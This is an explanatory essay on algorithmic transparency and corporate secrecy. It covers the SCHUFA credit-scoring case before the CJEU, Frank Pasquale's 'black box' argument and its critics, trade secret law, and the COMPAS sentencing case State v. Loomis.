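# Algorithmic transparency and economic power: trade secrecy, the "rogue algorithm" defence and who answers for harm

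## What algorithmic transparency means and why a model can be opaque

Algorithmic transparency means making known, to some audience, that an algorithm is in use, what goes into it, how it works or how well it performs. The term mostly concerns algorithms that help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a place at a school. Concern about these algorithms goes back to the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumers by computer. Companies that sell or use them often keep them secret. Critics, most famously the legal scholar Frank Pasquale in *The Black Box Society* (2015), argue that this secrecy protects profit and shields owners from blame. The companies answer that it protects their investment and stops people from cheating.

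### One refused loan

Some time before October 2018, a German lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers only as OQ. The lender had a negative report on her from SCHUFA, a private company that collects data on consumers and sells estimates of how likely they are to pay. Her case later reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), describes her exchange with SCHUFA. She asked the company for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she thought wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score (85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's commentary on the case, *To Score Is to Decide* (2023)) and described its method in broad terms. It refused to list the factors behind the score or their weights, which it called trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder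 takes reasonable steps to keep secret. SCHUFA added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Most disputes about secret algorithms involve the same five roles. In the SCHUFA case, SCHUFA is the developer, the firm that builds the model. The lender is the deployer, the firm or public body that uses the model to make or inform decisions. OQ is the decision subject, and the commissioner is the regulator. The fifth role is the rival, another credit agency that might copy the formula if it could read it. No rival appears in the case, but the trade secret claim makes no sense without one. One organisation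 can hold two of these roles. Amazon, as Cofone and Strandburg (2026) recount in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, developed its own tool for screening CVs, which systematically disadvantaged women.

OQ nearly had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA produced her score and a lender made the decision. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and so owed her no account of a decision. The lender had bought the score and could not have explained it. The Wiesbaden court called this a gap in legal protection. In December 2023 the CJEU closed the gap, at least for cases like hers, by ruling that producing a score already counts as an automated decision under European data protection law if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

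### What an owner can disclose, and to whom

People argue about whether a company should "disclose its algorithm" as though that were a single act. Cofone and Strandburg, two law professors, take it apart. For a credit score, an owner could reveal:

- that a score plays a part in the decision at all;
- the inputs, such as past repayments or the number of accounts, and how much each one counts;
- the training data, meaning the records of earlier borrowers from which the developer worked out those weights, and where they came from;
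- the objective, meaning the outcome that the score predicts, and how well that outcome stands in for what the lender really wants to know;
- the source code;
- the error profile, meaning how often the score leads to wrong refusals and wrong approvals, and for which groups;
- the reasons for one particular decision.

Many people think of source code when they hear the word transparency, but it may be among the least useful of these items for somebody in OQ's position. SCHUFA's method, as the CJEU describes it, assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the group has behaved. Part of the reason for her score is therefore in the data about other people. *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, the researcher danah boyd's 2016 remarks published by Data & Society, makes the same point about Facebook's News Feed: when a system ranks things for you by comparing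 you with everyone else, you learn nothing from the code alone, and handing over everyone else's data would violate their privacy.

boyd had a further example. In 2011 a programming error, later named Heartbleed, entered OpenSSL, a piece of security software whose code anyone can read. Hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on it, thousands of skilled people worked with it, everybody agreed on what it was supposed to do, and it still took until 2014 for anyone to notice. This is good evidence that publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny. It is weaker evidence that publication is useless, since outsiders could read and check the repair once someone had found the fault.

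The error profile, by contrast, reveals almost nothing about the formula, so a rival learns little from it, but it bears directly on whether the score is any good. Cofone and Strandburg would require every owner of a consequential system to publish at least its error profile and the distribution of outcomes across groups. They acknowledge that the true error rate is often unknown. A lender finds out which approved borrowers fail to pay, but never whether a refused applicant such as OQ would have paid. The owner therefore has to estimate how many refusals were wrong, and should publish its method with the figure.

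What an owner should disclose also depends on the audience. A person subject to a decision may want to know what to correct or improve, while the public wants to know whether the system is accurate and fair. A rival wants to copy the system or improve on it. Anything the owner posts on a website reaches all of them, which is a reason to disclose to narrower audiences, such as an auditor, an expert agency, or a court that reads the material under an order of confidentiality. A company that says "we cannot disclose this" has usually shown, at most, that it should not disclose a particular item to a particular audience.

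### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when outsiders cannot tell how it turns inputs into outputs. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) traces opacity to three sources. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is lack of technical literacy, since most people cannot read code or statistics and would not understand the system even if it were disclosed. The third is the complexity of machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from many examples, and the rule may combine so many variables that even its designers cannot follow it.

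The owner can remove only the secrecy at will, and SCHUFA has since shown how quickly an owner can do it. In March 2026 it replaced its old formula, without publishing it, with a new score that ranges from 100 to 999 points. Consumers can calculate the new score themselves by adding up the points for twelve criteria. We can infer little about SCHUFA's motives from its ability to make this change. By then the European judgment had gone against it, and a new German law on scoring was due in November.

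A lack of technical literacy is harder to overcome. An algorithm's owner can explain it in plain language, and SCHUFA says that people can now work out their score without statistical expertise. But *Transparency*, a chapter from the Tow Center's report on algorithmic accountability for journalists, points out that somebody must do the work of preparing an explanation and somebody must take the time to absorb it. People affected by a decision can sometimes rely on the expertise of a consumer group or an expert witness, but only once the algorithm is no longer secret.

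Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers are responsible for opacity caused by a model's complexity because they chose the model, though companies often present such opacity as no one's responsibility. They add that an explainable model often performs nearly as well as an opaque one. SCHUFA's own account supports them. The company says transparency became possible "by simplifying the complex world of SCHUFA scores", and Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score* that the number of criteria fell from about a hundred to twelve. So a good part of what OQ could not have understood in 2018, even with the file in front of her, was the result of a design choice.

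A table of points can rank borrowers tolerably well, but nobody has written one that recognises faces, and tasks of that kind have no simple alternative. Even then, a model's complexity gives its owner a reason not to explain only one item on the list above, the path from inputs to output. The owner of even the most opaque model can still say what data went in, what the model is meant to predict and how often it errs.

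### Transparency, explanation, accountability

Writers often use "transparency", "explanation" and "accountability" as if they meant the same thing. Transparency concerns the system, while an explanation covers why one decision came out as it did, in terms that the person asking can use. Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain a decision, be judged on it and bear consequences. OQ could have had any one of these without the other two.

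If SCHUFA had sent her all of its hundred-odd criteria and their weights in 2018, she would have had transparency but might still not have known why her application failed. A milder case appears in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), in which the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints from the first three months of the new score. One person in Saxony could not see which factors had caused a downgrade or how to recover from it. This may be partly because a fall from the old score to the new one depends on both formulas, and SCHUFA has disclosed only one of them.

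In the United States, OQ would have had an explanation without transparency. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, as Verfassungsblog notes, requires credit agencies to give consumers their scores and describe the "key factors" that lowered them. It doesn't require them to disclose the formula, so she would have received a short list of reasons and had to trust that they were the right ones.

SCHUFA could have been held accountable without OQ learning how it had scored her. The commissioner might have summoned SCHUFA, examined the weights in private and ordered a correction. SCHUFA would have explained itself to the commissioner, but OQ would have learned only that her score had changed. She could also have received the full formula and a letter of reasons while no one had the power to change the result. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation deals with transparency and accountability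 in separate articles. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and Article 22 lets them demand a human review and contest the outcome. How much information counts as meaningful is still in dispute. In October 2026, eight years after OQ's complaint, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four cases about how fully SCHUFA must explain its scores and sent the cases back to Dresden, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

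Accountability also needs a standard to judge by, which disclosure cannot supply. boyd makes this point most forcefully, in remarks for Data & Society, saying that people who look inside a system for unfairness have often not settled what they mean by fair. In one complaint from the vzbv collection, for example, a consumer in Hesse understood that where you live and how long you have lived there can affect the score, but still asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" A statistician might reply that people who have just moved default more often, if that is what the data show, but the consumer could accept the statistic and still object to its use.

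### Economic power

Economic power, in the sense that matters to OQ, is the ability to set terms that others cannot inspect, contest or escape. Economists usually define market power as the ability to hold prices above the competitive level. That definition would not cover her situation, because SCHUFA's customers are the banks and she has no contract with SCHUFA that she could cancel.

It is almost impossible for adults in Germany to avoid SCHUFA. The company says it holds data on about 68 million people, which vzbv estimates is nearly every adult in the country, and opening a current account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly triggers a credit check. Schaaf (2026) writes in *Schufa* that people looking for a flat often need a SCHUFA report too, and describes the company as one of a few gatekeepers to economic participation, while still a private corporation with high returns.

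In principle, people can contest a score. In the vzbv complaints, one person who wanted to correct the recorded age of an address was told this would require an official certificate, at their own expense. Another asked for a review and was told only that the score was correct and could not be changed. The federation picked these cases because they were striking, and warns that they don't show how common such treatment is. They do show that inspection can improve a great deal while the other two conditions barely improve.

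Publishing a score's formula might even increase its influence on behaviour, because people can follow a known formula more exactly than a secret one. Some of the same consumers said they now felt compelled to live by the criteria, for instance by not switching to a cheaper provider because a new contract lowers the score.

Keeping an algorithm secret can serve its owner. According to the Tow Center, companies limit disclosure because competitors might copy the system, users might manipulate it, and the details might damage the company's reputation. Society could also have an interest in preventing copying and manipulation. Protecting the company's reputation serves only the company, and outsiders cannot tell which reason is behind a refusal to disclose.

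Openness can also serve the owner. SCHUFA advertises its new credit score as the world's first "completely transparent" one, and stresses that individuals and companies now see the same number. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that banks could also buy a separate mortgage score, with different criteria and weights, and draw further information from a pool of up to 40 data points. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a comment in a trade publication that had welcomed the new score, did not object to banks wanting finer models for a €500,000 mortgage than for a €5,000 loan. It criticised SCHUFA for promising consumers transparency while selling banks tools that the promise did not cover.

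## Pasquale's argument that secrecy is a form of power

SCHUFA knew enough about OQ to score her, but she could not find out how it had calculated the score. Pasquale's best-known book, *The Black Box Society* (2015), is about imbalances of this kind. It examines three industries, which he labels reputation (credit bureaus, and the data brokers that trade in personal information), search and finance. He counts the ability to scrutinise others while avoiding scrutiny among the most important forms of power. If he is right, a secret formula gives a company both an advantage over its rivals and power over the people it makes decisions about, because they know too little to challenge those decisions.

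A black box can be a recording device, like the one in an aircraft, or a system whose inputs and outputs we can observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other. Pasquale thinks people now live with both, since firms record what people do and then run the recordings through systems that outsiders cannot follow. He compares the result to a one-way mirror that lets firms watch us without being seen. In a footnote he adds a third meaning, from writing on the sociologist Bruno Latour, in which a black box is a result that everyone accepts without asking where it came from, as we accept that water is H2O. He wrote the book partly to stop people from accepting the output of internet and finance firms in that way.

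### The premises

Pasquale starts by claiming that firms observe people closely while hiding their own methods. Credit bureaus, search engines and banks turn personal data into scores, rankings and risk estimates, and outsiders learn how only in the rare cases when a whistleblower sues or leaks. This empirical claim would be false if people could routinely find out how firms had scored them.

The mirror metaphor is less convincing about close observation than about hidden methods. In *Data Access and AI Explainability*, Pasquale (2025) himself retells a story that shows how poor the observation can be. Acxiom, a large data broker, sold a database of people with a "diabetes interest" that included a 42-year-old technology worker who did not have the disease and knew of no link to it. The firm still keeps its advantage, because buyers act on the list whether or not it is right, and few of the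 people on it are likely to know that it exists.

Secrecy also prevents anyone from counting such errors across the industry. Credit reports are a partial exception, since Americans have a right to see theirs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, examined a large sample of these reports in the early 2010s. Scores changed for slightly more than one consumer in ten after the bureaus corrected mistakes, and by more than 25 points for about one in twenty. Pasquale estimates that over ten million Americans may have lost credit or paid more for it because of faulty records.

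Pasquale next argues that law, rather than the nature of markets, determines much of what outsiders can know. Statutes on privacy, trade secrecy and freedom of information prevent some inquiries from starting. When the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to release data on pesticides, for instance, Monsanto fought the release by calling the formulations a trade secret. Alan Greenspan, a former head of the US central bank, instead called the forces behind today's markets "unredeemably opaque", and the economist Friedrich Hayek had long before treated the limits of central knowledge as a barrier to government intervention. Pasquale grants that if Greenspan is right, leaving markets alone looks like the only reasonable policy.

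Pasquale goes further, arguing that a prediction about who will repay a loan or click on an advertisement is valuable only while it is exclusive, and stays exclusive only because the state will act against anyone who discloses it. This is slightly overstated, since a company can also keep a formula exclusive by locking it up. But he is still right that a government that enforces trade secrets has already intervened in the market for information, so it cannot claim that secrecy is not its concern. In Joseph and Pasquale (2014), *Interview on the Black Box Society*, a conversation with the law professor and poet Lawrence Joseph, he argues more hopefully that if the most powerful firms owe their position to law and policy, then legislatures and courts can change it.

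Comparing periods or countries could test the premise about law. If a legislature narrowed trade secret protection and outsiders learned no more than before, then restricted access or complexity had been keeping the information hidden. SCHUFA's change of formula after the European judgment fits Pasquale's view, but the timing of one company's decision is weak evidence.

The remaining premise is that firms can produce ignorance and profit from it. The historian Robert Proctor calls the study of such ignorance "agnotology", and Pasquale told Joseph that it was the book's central subject. His clearest examples come from finance, where investment banks and hedge funds made billions from sellers who didn't understand the value of what they held and buyers who didn't understand the problems with what they were getting. Firms can also profit by escaping the law. In a May 2015 talk quoted in the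 blog post *Algorithmic power*, Pasquale called black-boxed decisions "an open invitation to regulatory arbitrage", meaning that firms can use them to get around rules on discrimination or due process without openly breaking any.

Some firms profit from ignorance, but this doesn't show that a given firm keeps its secrets for that reason. Pasquale calls the "darker motives" behind corporate secrecy obvious, but he can't show that they are. He can cite litigation that revealed that some drug companies published their most favourable studies and hid others. He has no comparable evidence for most search rankings or credit scores, and he admits as much when he says that whether Google ranks sites in good faith is "anyone's guess" so long as its algorithm stays secret.

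### Real secrecy, legal secrecy and obfuscation

Two of the three strategies Pasquale describes for keeping a black box closed are real secrecy and legal secrecy. Real secrecy is a barrier, such as a locked door or a password, that keeps unauthorised people from the content. Google's search engineers work on what he calls a "closed system", the company's own copies of the web, while outsiders see only the list of results. Legal secrecy is a duty to keep quiet, imposed on people who already know the information. A bank clerk may not tell friends what is in a customer's account, and in the credit industry the same kind of duty covers formulas. Pasquale (2010), in *Beyond Innovation and Competition*, gives the FICO score, which American lenders use to sort applicants, as an example of a trade secret that regulates how people compete for credit.

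Obfuscation is deliberate concealment once secrecy has failed. A firm that must answer a request for information might deliver 30 million pages, leaving the investigator to search for the one that matters. In finance, an investment prospectus can run to hundreds of pages and refer to other documents that refer to still others, some of which contradict the first. When the law professor Frank Partnoy and the journalist Jesse Eisinger looked into the accounts of American banks in early 2013, a hedge fund manager told them that no major institution's financial statements gave "a meaningful clue" about its risks. The banks had published those statements, but it is harder to establish whether they meant them to be unreadable. Pasquale acknowledges in a note that complexity is sometimes a natural result of modern business.

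Firms combine these strategies in practice, but distinguishing them is useful because they call for different remedies. An inspector with a right of entry can get past a locked door, and a legislature can write an exception to a duty of silence, but neither remedy helps much when the information is buried in 30 million pages.

Pasquale calls the result in every case "opacity", which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility". Following G. K. Chesterton, he keeps the word "mystery" for things that nobody could ever explain, so calling a credit score opaque, in his sense, implies that somebody could make it understandable. Critics replied that, for modern software, this assumes what needs to be proved. The reviewer David Auerbach objected that even insiders can't control the effects of their algorithms, and asked who has time to check hundreds of millions of classifications.

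In a post for the London School of Economics in early 2016, Pasquale argued that complex algorithms can still be regulated. However complicated a scoring system is, he wrote, a person can understand a list of the data that went into it, and can object if the list includes health records. Governments can also deny licences and other privileges to a bank that cannot explain its loan decisions in ordinary language, and they can regulate results. He quotes the chief executive of the lender Affirm, who said of one loan, "I wouldn't know. Our math model says [the borrower's] OK." The company's lawyer added that it wanted to avoid a tool that seemed neutral but whose impact was not. A regulator could check that impact without following the mathematics. This is a good answer to people who think complexity puts an algorithm beyond regulation. But if nobody can explain how a model gets from data to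 score, Pasquale's proposals limit where a firm may use it without making it easier to understand.

### Why disclosure is only a step

Pasquale sees transparency as "an interim step on the road to intelligibility". In *The Black Box Society* he warns that it "may simply provoke complexity" that defeats understanding as effectively as secrecy does. He says financiers responded to plain-language disclosure rules by making their transactions more complicated. He therefore wants regulators to limit complexity that brings no substantial gain in efficiency, and suggests that transactions too complex to explain to outsiders should perhaps not be allowed.

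Intelligibility, for Pasquale, doesn't require everybody to understand the machinery. Most drivers don't know how an engine works, he says, but they can tell whether the car gets them there safely. A person refused credit because of a bad score can't tell whether a better system would have approved her.

His remedy, developed in the 2010 article, is qualified transparency, under which a company discloses its methods only to trusted examiners. The article concerns search engines and internet service providers, and one of its cases shows why he did not want to rely on users. A customer of Comcast, then the largest American broadband provider, needed six weeks of detective work to conclude that the company appeared to be blocking file sharing with fake data packets that seemed to come from the user. Regulators had similar difficulty. In 2002 the FTC had told search engines to separate paid results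 from unpaid ones, but it could not check whether they complied without knowing how they produced the unpaid results.

Pasquale proposed an Internet Intermediary Regulatory Council, staffed by engineers and programmers as well as lawyers. It would investigate complaints from competitors and the public, open its own inquiries, and refer disputes it couldn't settle to the FTC or the Federal Communications Commission. To protect trade secrets, its experts might spend several days together studying a company's methods in a "reading room", without taking anything away. The monitoring would have to be continuous, because companies don't keep all their data and a regulator that waited for a dispute would start too late. He also thought a standing body would do better than the courts, where each judge would have to learn the technology from the beginning and only the richest plaintiffs could afford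 to try.

This arrangement answers the usual objection that publication would help cheats, since spammers would not have access to the material. In the book he adds that independent reviewers should soon be able to understand the important systems, and that the public record should follow over years and decades.

The scheme then depends on the examiners. Pasquale's model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews secret government surveillance and itself sits in secret, so the public has to take its diligence largely on trust. In a footnote he quotes the legal scholar David Levine, who had studied voting machines and doubted that a body chosen by the state would reliably protect the public. Pasquale adds to this worry in the book, where he describes how officials move on to well-paid jobs in the industries they oversee and become reluctant to do anything that might spoil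 their chances. An examiner with privileged access to Google's ranking methods would be an attractive hire for Google. In 2010 he left open whether the council should be public or private, but its examiners would face this temptation in either case.

### From repairing systems to asking whether they should exist

In May 2018 Pasquale told Guo and Levin, in an interview also titled *The Black Box Society*, that his book had been too cautious in balancing companies' trade secrets against the public's right to know. Where firms rank and rate people, he now said, "forget about trade secrecy". He credited the economist Darrick Hamilton, who wanted credit-scoring algorithms to be public property and open to political dispute. Pasquale also wanted large data brokers to need a licence and to report publicly where they got their data, who bought it and what they inferred from it. Part of his reason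 was that his earlier proposals relied on years of patient work by expert agencies, and the Trump administration had no interest in that work.

He had also come to doubt that understanding a system does much to reduce its owner's power. Nesta's *Law Professor Frank Pasquale Q&A*, another interview from Trump's first term, reports that he had given a lecture called "From Black Box to Black Hole". He argued there that money and power would keep flowing to a few very large technology and finance firms even if systems became easier to explain, and he now favoured breaking some of them up. This is a substantial change in his argument, because if a company keeps its power over people after explaining its systems, that power did not depend mainly on secrecy.

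SCHUFA's published score offers a rough test of Pasquale's argument. If banks and landlords use it as they used the old one, and people still can't avoid it or effectively contest it, the secrecy of the old formula would seem to have been a small part of SCHUFA's power. The test is imperfect because SCHUFA also sells separate tools to banks.

In *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, published by the LPE Project in 2019, Pasquale divides work on algorithmic accountability into two waves. Researchers in the first wave try to improve existing systems. When they find that facial recognition fails more often on minority faces, they work to make it equally accurate for everyone. Researchers in the second wave ask whether a system should be used at all and, if so, who should govern it. They would ban facial recognition, or license it only for socially useful purposes, because making it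 equally accurate for everyone does not stop it from being a tool of oppression.

Pasquale's criticism of lending goes beyond secrecy. He cites research by Kevin Donovan and Emma Park on loan apps in Kenya, some of which charged as much as 100 percent interest a year. A lender could publish its formula, prove that it treats every group alike, and still charge that rate. Pasquale thinks the two waves have largely complemented each other so far, because opposition slows deployment and gives reformers time. But he expects them to clash, for example when reformers want to add more minority faces to a database that other critics want to abolish.

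His 2025 work returns to what individuals can find out, using the example of an invented loan applicant called Alice. A lender collects 500 data points on each of 100,000 people, including websites they visited, music playlists and arrests. It finds 450 of the 500 for Alice and fills in the other 50 from people in its data who live within ten miles of her. It also discards her fifty visits in one day to the *New York Times* website as a browser glitch. Of the five models that then assess her, four predict that she will pay on time and one predicts that she will default. The lender refuses her because its internal guidance restricts credit for anyone whom even one model classes as a defaulter.

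Alice could study all five models and still miss what went wrong, because the lender took a tenth of her data from her neighbours and the rule that led to her rejection was in a guidance document. Pasquale wants people like her to have a right to see the data and to receive a meaningful account of how it was used. He notes that at least one European credit bureau has invoked trade secrecy to limit such rights.

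### The critics

Free-market policy analysts think Pasquale and his allies are wrong to demand transparency. In *Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Stapp (2018) proposes dropping transparency requirements and holding those who deploy algorithms responsible for significant harm to consumers. Drawing on a report by Joshua New and Daniel Castro, Stapp argues that a machine-learning model may remain incomprehensible even to someone with all its code and data, and that disclosure would invite copying and manipulation. Laws against discrimination in housing and finance already apply, whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. Stapp also quotes the investor Vijay Pande to argue that human judgement is a black box too, yet nobody demands that people disclose how their brains work.

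Much of this criticism does not apply to Pasquale, who did not propose publishing source code and who also wants to regulate outcomes. Stapp is right that a regulator can often judge a result without understanding the process behind it, but somebody has to notice the harm first. OQ could not have shown from her own refusal that her score was wrong, and the records that would reveal a pattern of wrong refusals belong to the companies. Stapp partly concedes this by allowing that, for important decisions by complex algorithms, the law might require error analysis and proof that the deployer followed a regular procedure. Meeting those requirements would already involve disclosing information to somebody. The remaining disagreement is about how much an examiner should see before anyone has proved harm.

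Nicole Dewandre, a European Commission official who draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, raises a different objection. In *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society*, she finds in Pasquale's book a modern belief that people need only knowledge and control to be free. She points out that the obvious remedy for a one-way mirror is clear glass, which would let citizens watch the companies that watch them. She thinks this would exhaust citizens, who would spend their time monitoring companies that ought to behave decently anyway, and the companies might conclude that misconduct is acceptable until somebody sees it. She also doubts that a firm with a great deal of data has anything like absolute knowledge, and the case of the man on the diabetes list supports her.

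Dewandre's complaint about exhausting work is strongest against individual rights of access, because Alice would have to suspect a problem, file a request, make sense of the reply, and then do it all again with the next lender. It is weaker against qualified transparency, where paid specialists do the monitoring. Dewandre welcomes Pasquale's plans for better watchers and prefers his ideal of intelligibility to transparency. She also wants a shared understanding of proper conduct and companies that care about more than profit, but she says little about how to get such companies. Until they exist, somebody will have to monitor the companies that care only about profit.

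In a review of *The Black Box Society*, Rubel (2016) asks what is wrong with a black box. Secret scoring matters to job applicants partly because jobs are scarce and employers hold most of the bargaining power. Secret rankings matter because Google dominates search. The harms differ, and secrecy may be the only thing the cases share. Rubel then separates two reasons for openness. It might be useful, because it would give people some control over their reputations or because exposure would force companies to reform. Or companies might owe it to people out of respect, because nobody should have to live under secret rules.

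Rubel reads Pasquale as defending transparency mainly for its usefulness, and quotes his prediction that the more people learn about corporate black boxes, "the more pressure will mount to change them". That prediction is empirical, and it would fail if companies disclosed bad practices and nothing happened. One of Pasquale's own examples suggests this can happen. He blames black boxes for much of the weakness of American enforcement, and mentions an FTC fine of $22.5 million that Google could earn back in about four hours. But the fine and Google's revenue were both public, so anyone could work out how small the fine was, and penalties still stayed small.

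Evidence of this kind doesn't weaken the argument from respect, which holds even if OQ could have done nothing with the formula used to score her once she had it. But someone who accepts that argument can't be satisfied with qualified transparency, because OQ still wouldn't know how SCHUFA had scored her, even though the experts in the reading room would.

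## How trade secret law keeps commercial models closed

SCHUFA told OQ that the weights behind her score were trade secrets. She could not check this because she would have needed to see the weights. Many disputes over secret algorithms begin with a company making the same claim, which the other side has to accept unless a judge asks for proof.

### What counts as a trade secret

US federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and if the information is worth money because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily work it out by proper means. Nearly every state uses a similar test, and the European Union adopted almost the same one in 2016.

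A company doesn't have to register a trade secret or have it examined in advance. A credit bureau that restricts access to its formula and makes its staff and customers sign confidentiality agreements has probably done enough to qualify for protection. The protection can also cover the choice of training data, how engineers cleaned it, and even failed experiments, since a rival that knew about them would save money by not repeating them.

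A patent would protect the bureau even against a rival that independently develops the same invention, which a trade secret does not. But a patent applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The patent office normally publishes the application after eighteen months, and the patent expires twenty years after filing. A trade secret requires no publication and has no fixed term. Secrecy also suits a product that changes often, since a developer that retrains its model every year could receive a patent on a model it no longer uses. And many scoring methods might not qualify for a patent, because the US Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable. Firms therefore have good private reasons to choose secrecy, whether or not it encourages innovation.

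Trade secret law usually lets a rival use the same information if it works it out independently, or if it buys the product and takes it apart (reverse engineering). These limits on secrecy work tolerably well for a lock or a sauce, which anybody can buy and study, but poorly for a credit score. Each consumer sees only her own score and often only some of the inputs, so anyone who wants to reconstruct the formula must first persuade thousands of strangers to share their files. German campaigners tried this with SCHUFA in 2018, in a project called OpenSCHUFA. A few thousand people sent in their reports, and journalists found oddities in them but could not recover the formula from a sample of volunteers.

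Independent invention fails because a rival can hire equally good statisticians but still needs repayment records to build a scoring model, and lenders send those to the established bureaus. If a rival does succeed, it benefits from having its own secret formula, but OQ still knows no more about SCHUFA's.

### How a claim of secrecy stops an inquiry

Suppose a reporter wants to know how the courts in her county estimate which defendants are dangerous. The county bought the software from a private vendor, and the contract requires it to protect the vendor's confidential information. The county may never have received the model's weights. Officials can truthfully say that they don't have the information she wants, or that releasing it would breach the contract.

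A reporter can request records under a freedom-of-information law, but these laws usually exempt trade secrets. The federal law also exempts confidential commercial information, a much wider category. Federal courts used to ask whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm to the company that supplied the information. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now qualifies as confidential if the company customarily and actually keeps it private, at least when the government has assured the company that it will stay private.

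*Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), by the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, describes 42 records requests to public bodies in 23 states about six predictive programs. The responses mostly contained too little information to judge how the programs worked. Vendors' secrecy claims were one obstacle, but many agencies had also never asked for the relevant records or kept them. Changing trade secret law would not fix that second problem.

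A criminal defendant can go further than a reporter, because a court can order a company to produce evidence. The company may respond by claiming trade secret privilege, an evidentiary privilege that lets it withhold relevant evidence from the court. This privilege is conditional. In California, for example, it applies only if it "will not tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". Typically the company must show that it has a trade secret, and the defendant must then show why he needs it, which means explaining what he expects to find in a program he has not seen.

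That leaves testing the system from outside. Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, but a contract can forbid it, and software licences and websites' terms of use often do. A researcher who invents job applicants to see whether a hiring site treats them differently will probably break the site's terms. A federal judge in Washington ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that such research would not be a crime under the federal hacking statute. The site can still close the researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

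Law professor Sonia Katyal's 2019 article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* looks partly to whistleblowers, because proprietary algorithms are hard to obtain through discovery in court and legislators have been slow to act. Outsiders may not even know that there is something to ask about. Katyal quotes a lawyer for job seekers who accused Facebook of letting employers aim job advertisements only at men: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Insiders who do know take a risk by speaking. Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles, risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements. Since 2016, federal trade secret law has given immunity to people who report a suspected violation of the law, in confidence, to the government or a lawyer. This gives much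 less protection to an employee who knows only that a lawful score is not very accurate.

### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS score

The best-known American case about a secret algorithm is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the state's corrections department gave the judge a report that included his results from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit further crimes. A private company, Northpointe, developed COMPAS, which uses an interview with the offender and the criminal record. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales: offending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.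 The judge cited the assessment among his reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Northpointe called the way COMPAS weighted its factors a trade secret and would not disclose it. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because a defendant is entitled to be sentenced on accurate information and he could not tell whether the score was accurate. He also objected that COMPAS judged him by the behaviour of a group and took his sex into account.

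The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis could check and correct the information behind the score, because it came from his own answers and his public record, and he had received a report listing them. This is the weakest part of the decision, because a defendant can confirm every input and still not know whether the formula turns those inputs into a good prediction.

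The court did limit what judges may do with a score. They may consider it, for instance when deciding whether a low-risk offender could safely serve a sentence outside prison, or how closely to supervise somebody. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison a person or for how long, and they must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence. Any report to a judge that contains a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning that:

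- the vendor has relied on the program's proprietary nature to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates risk;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin;
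- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads the warning learns to be careful with the score, but not how far to discount it. The judge knows that the weights are secret and that there may be a racial disparity, but still sees a bar chart showing high risk and has no specific evidence against it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The justices had asked the lawyers how it worked but got no satisfactory answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it over her objection.

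*Loomis* is a limited precedent, partly because the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. No one in the case established that the weights were a trade secret. Northpointe was not a party, and the court treated the company's description of its own product as settled.

### Wexler's case against the privilege

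In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that companies should have no trade secret privilege in criminal cases. She has also written about Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation who lost a bid for parole after COMPAS rated him a high risk. His experience undermines the reasoning in *Loomis*. He went through the inputs, as the Wisconsin court thought a defendant could, and found what he believed was a wrong answer to one question. But he could not show how much the mistake mattered, because he didn't know the question's weight.

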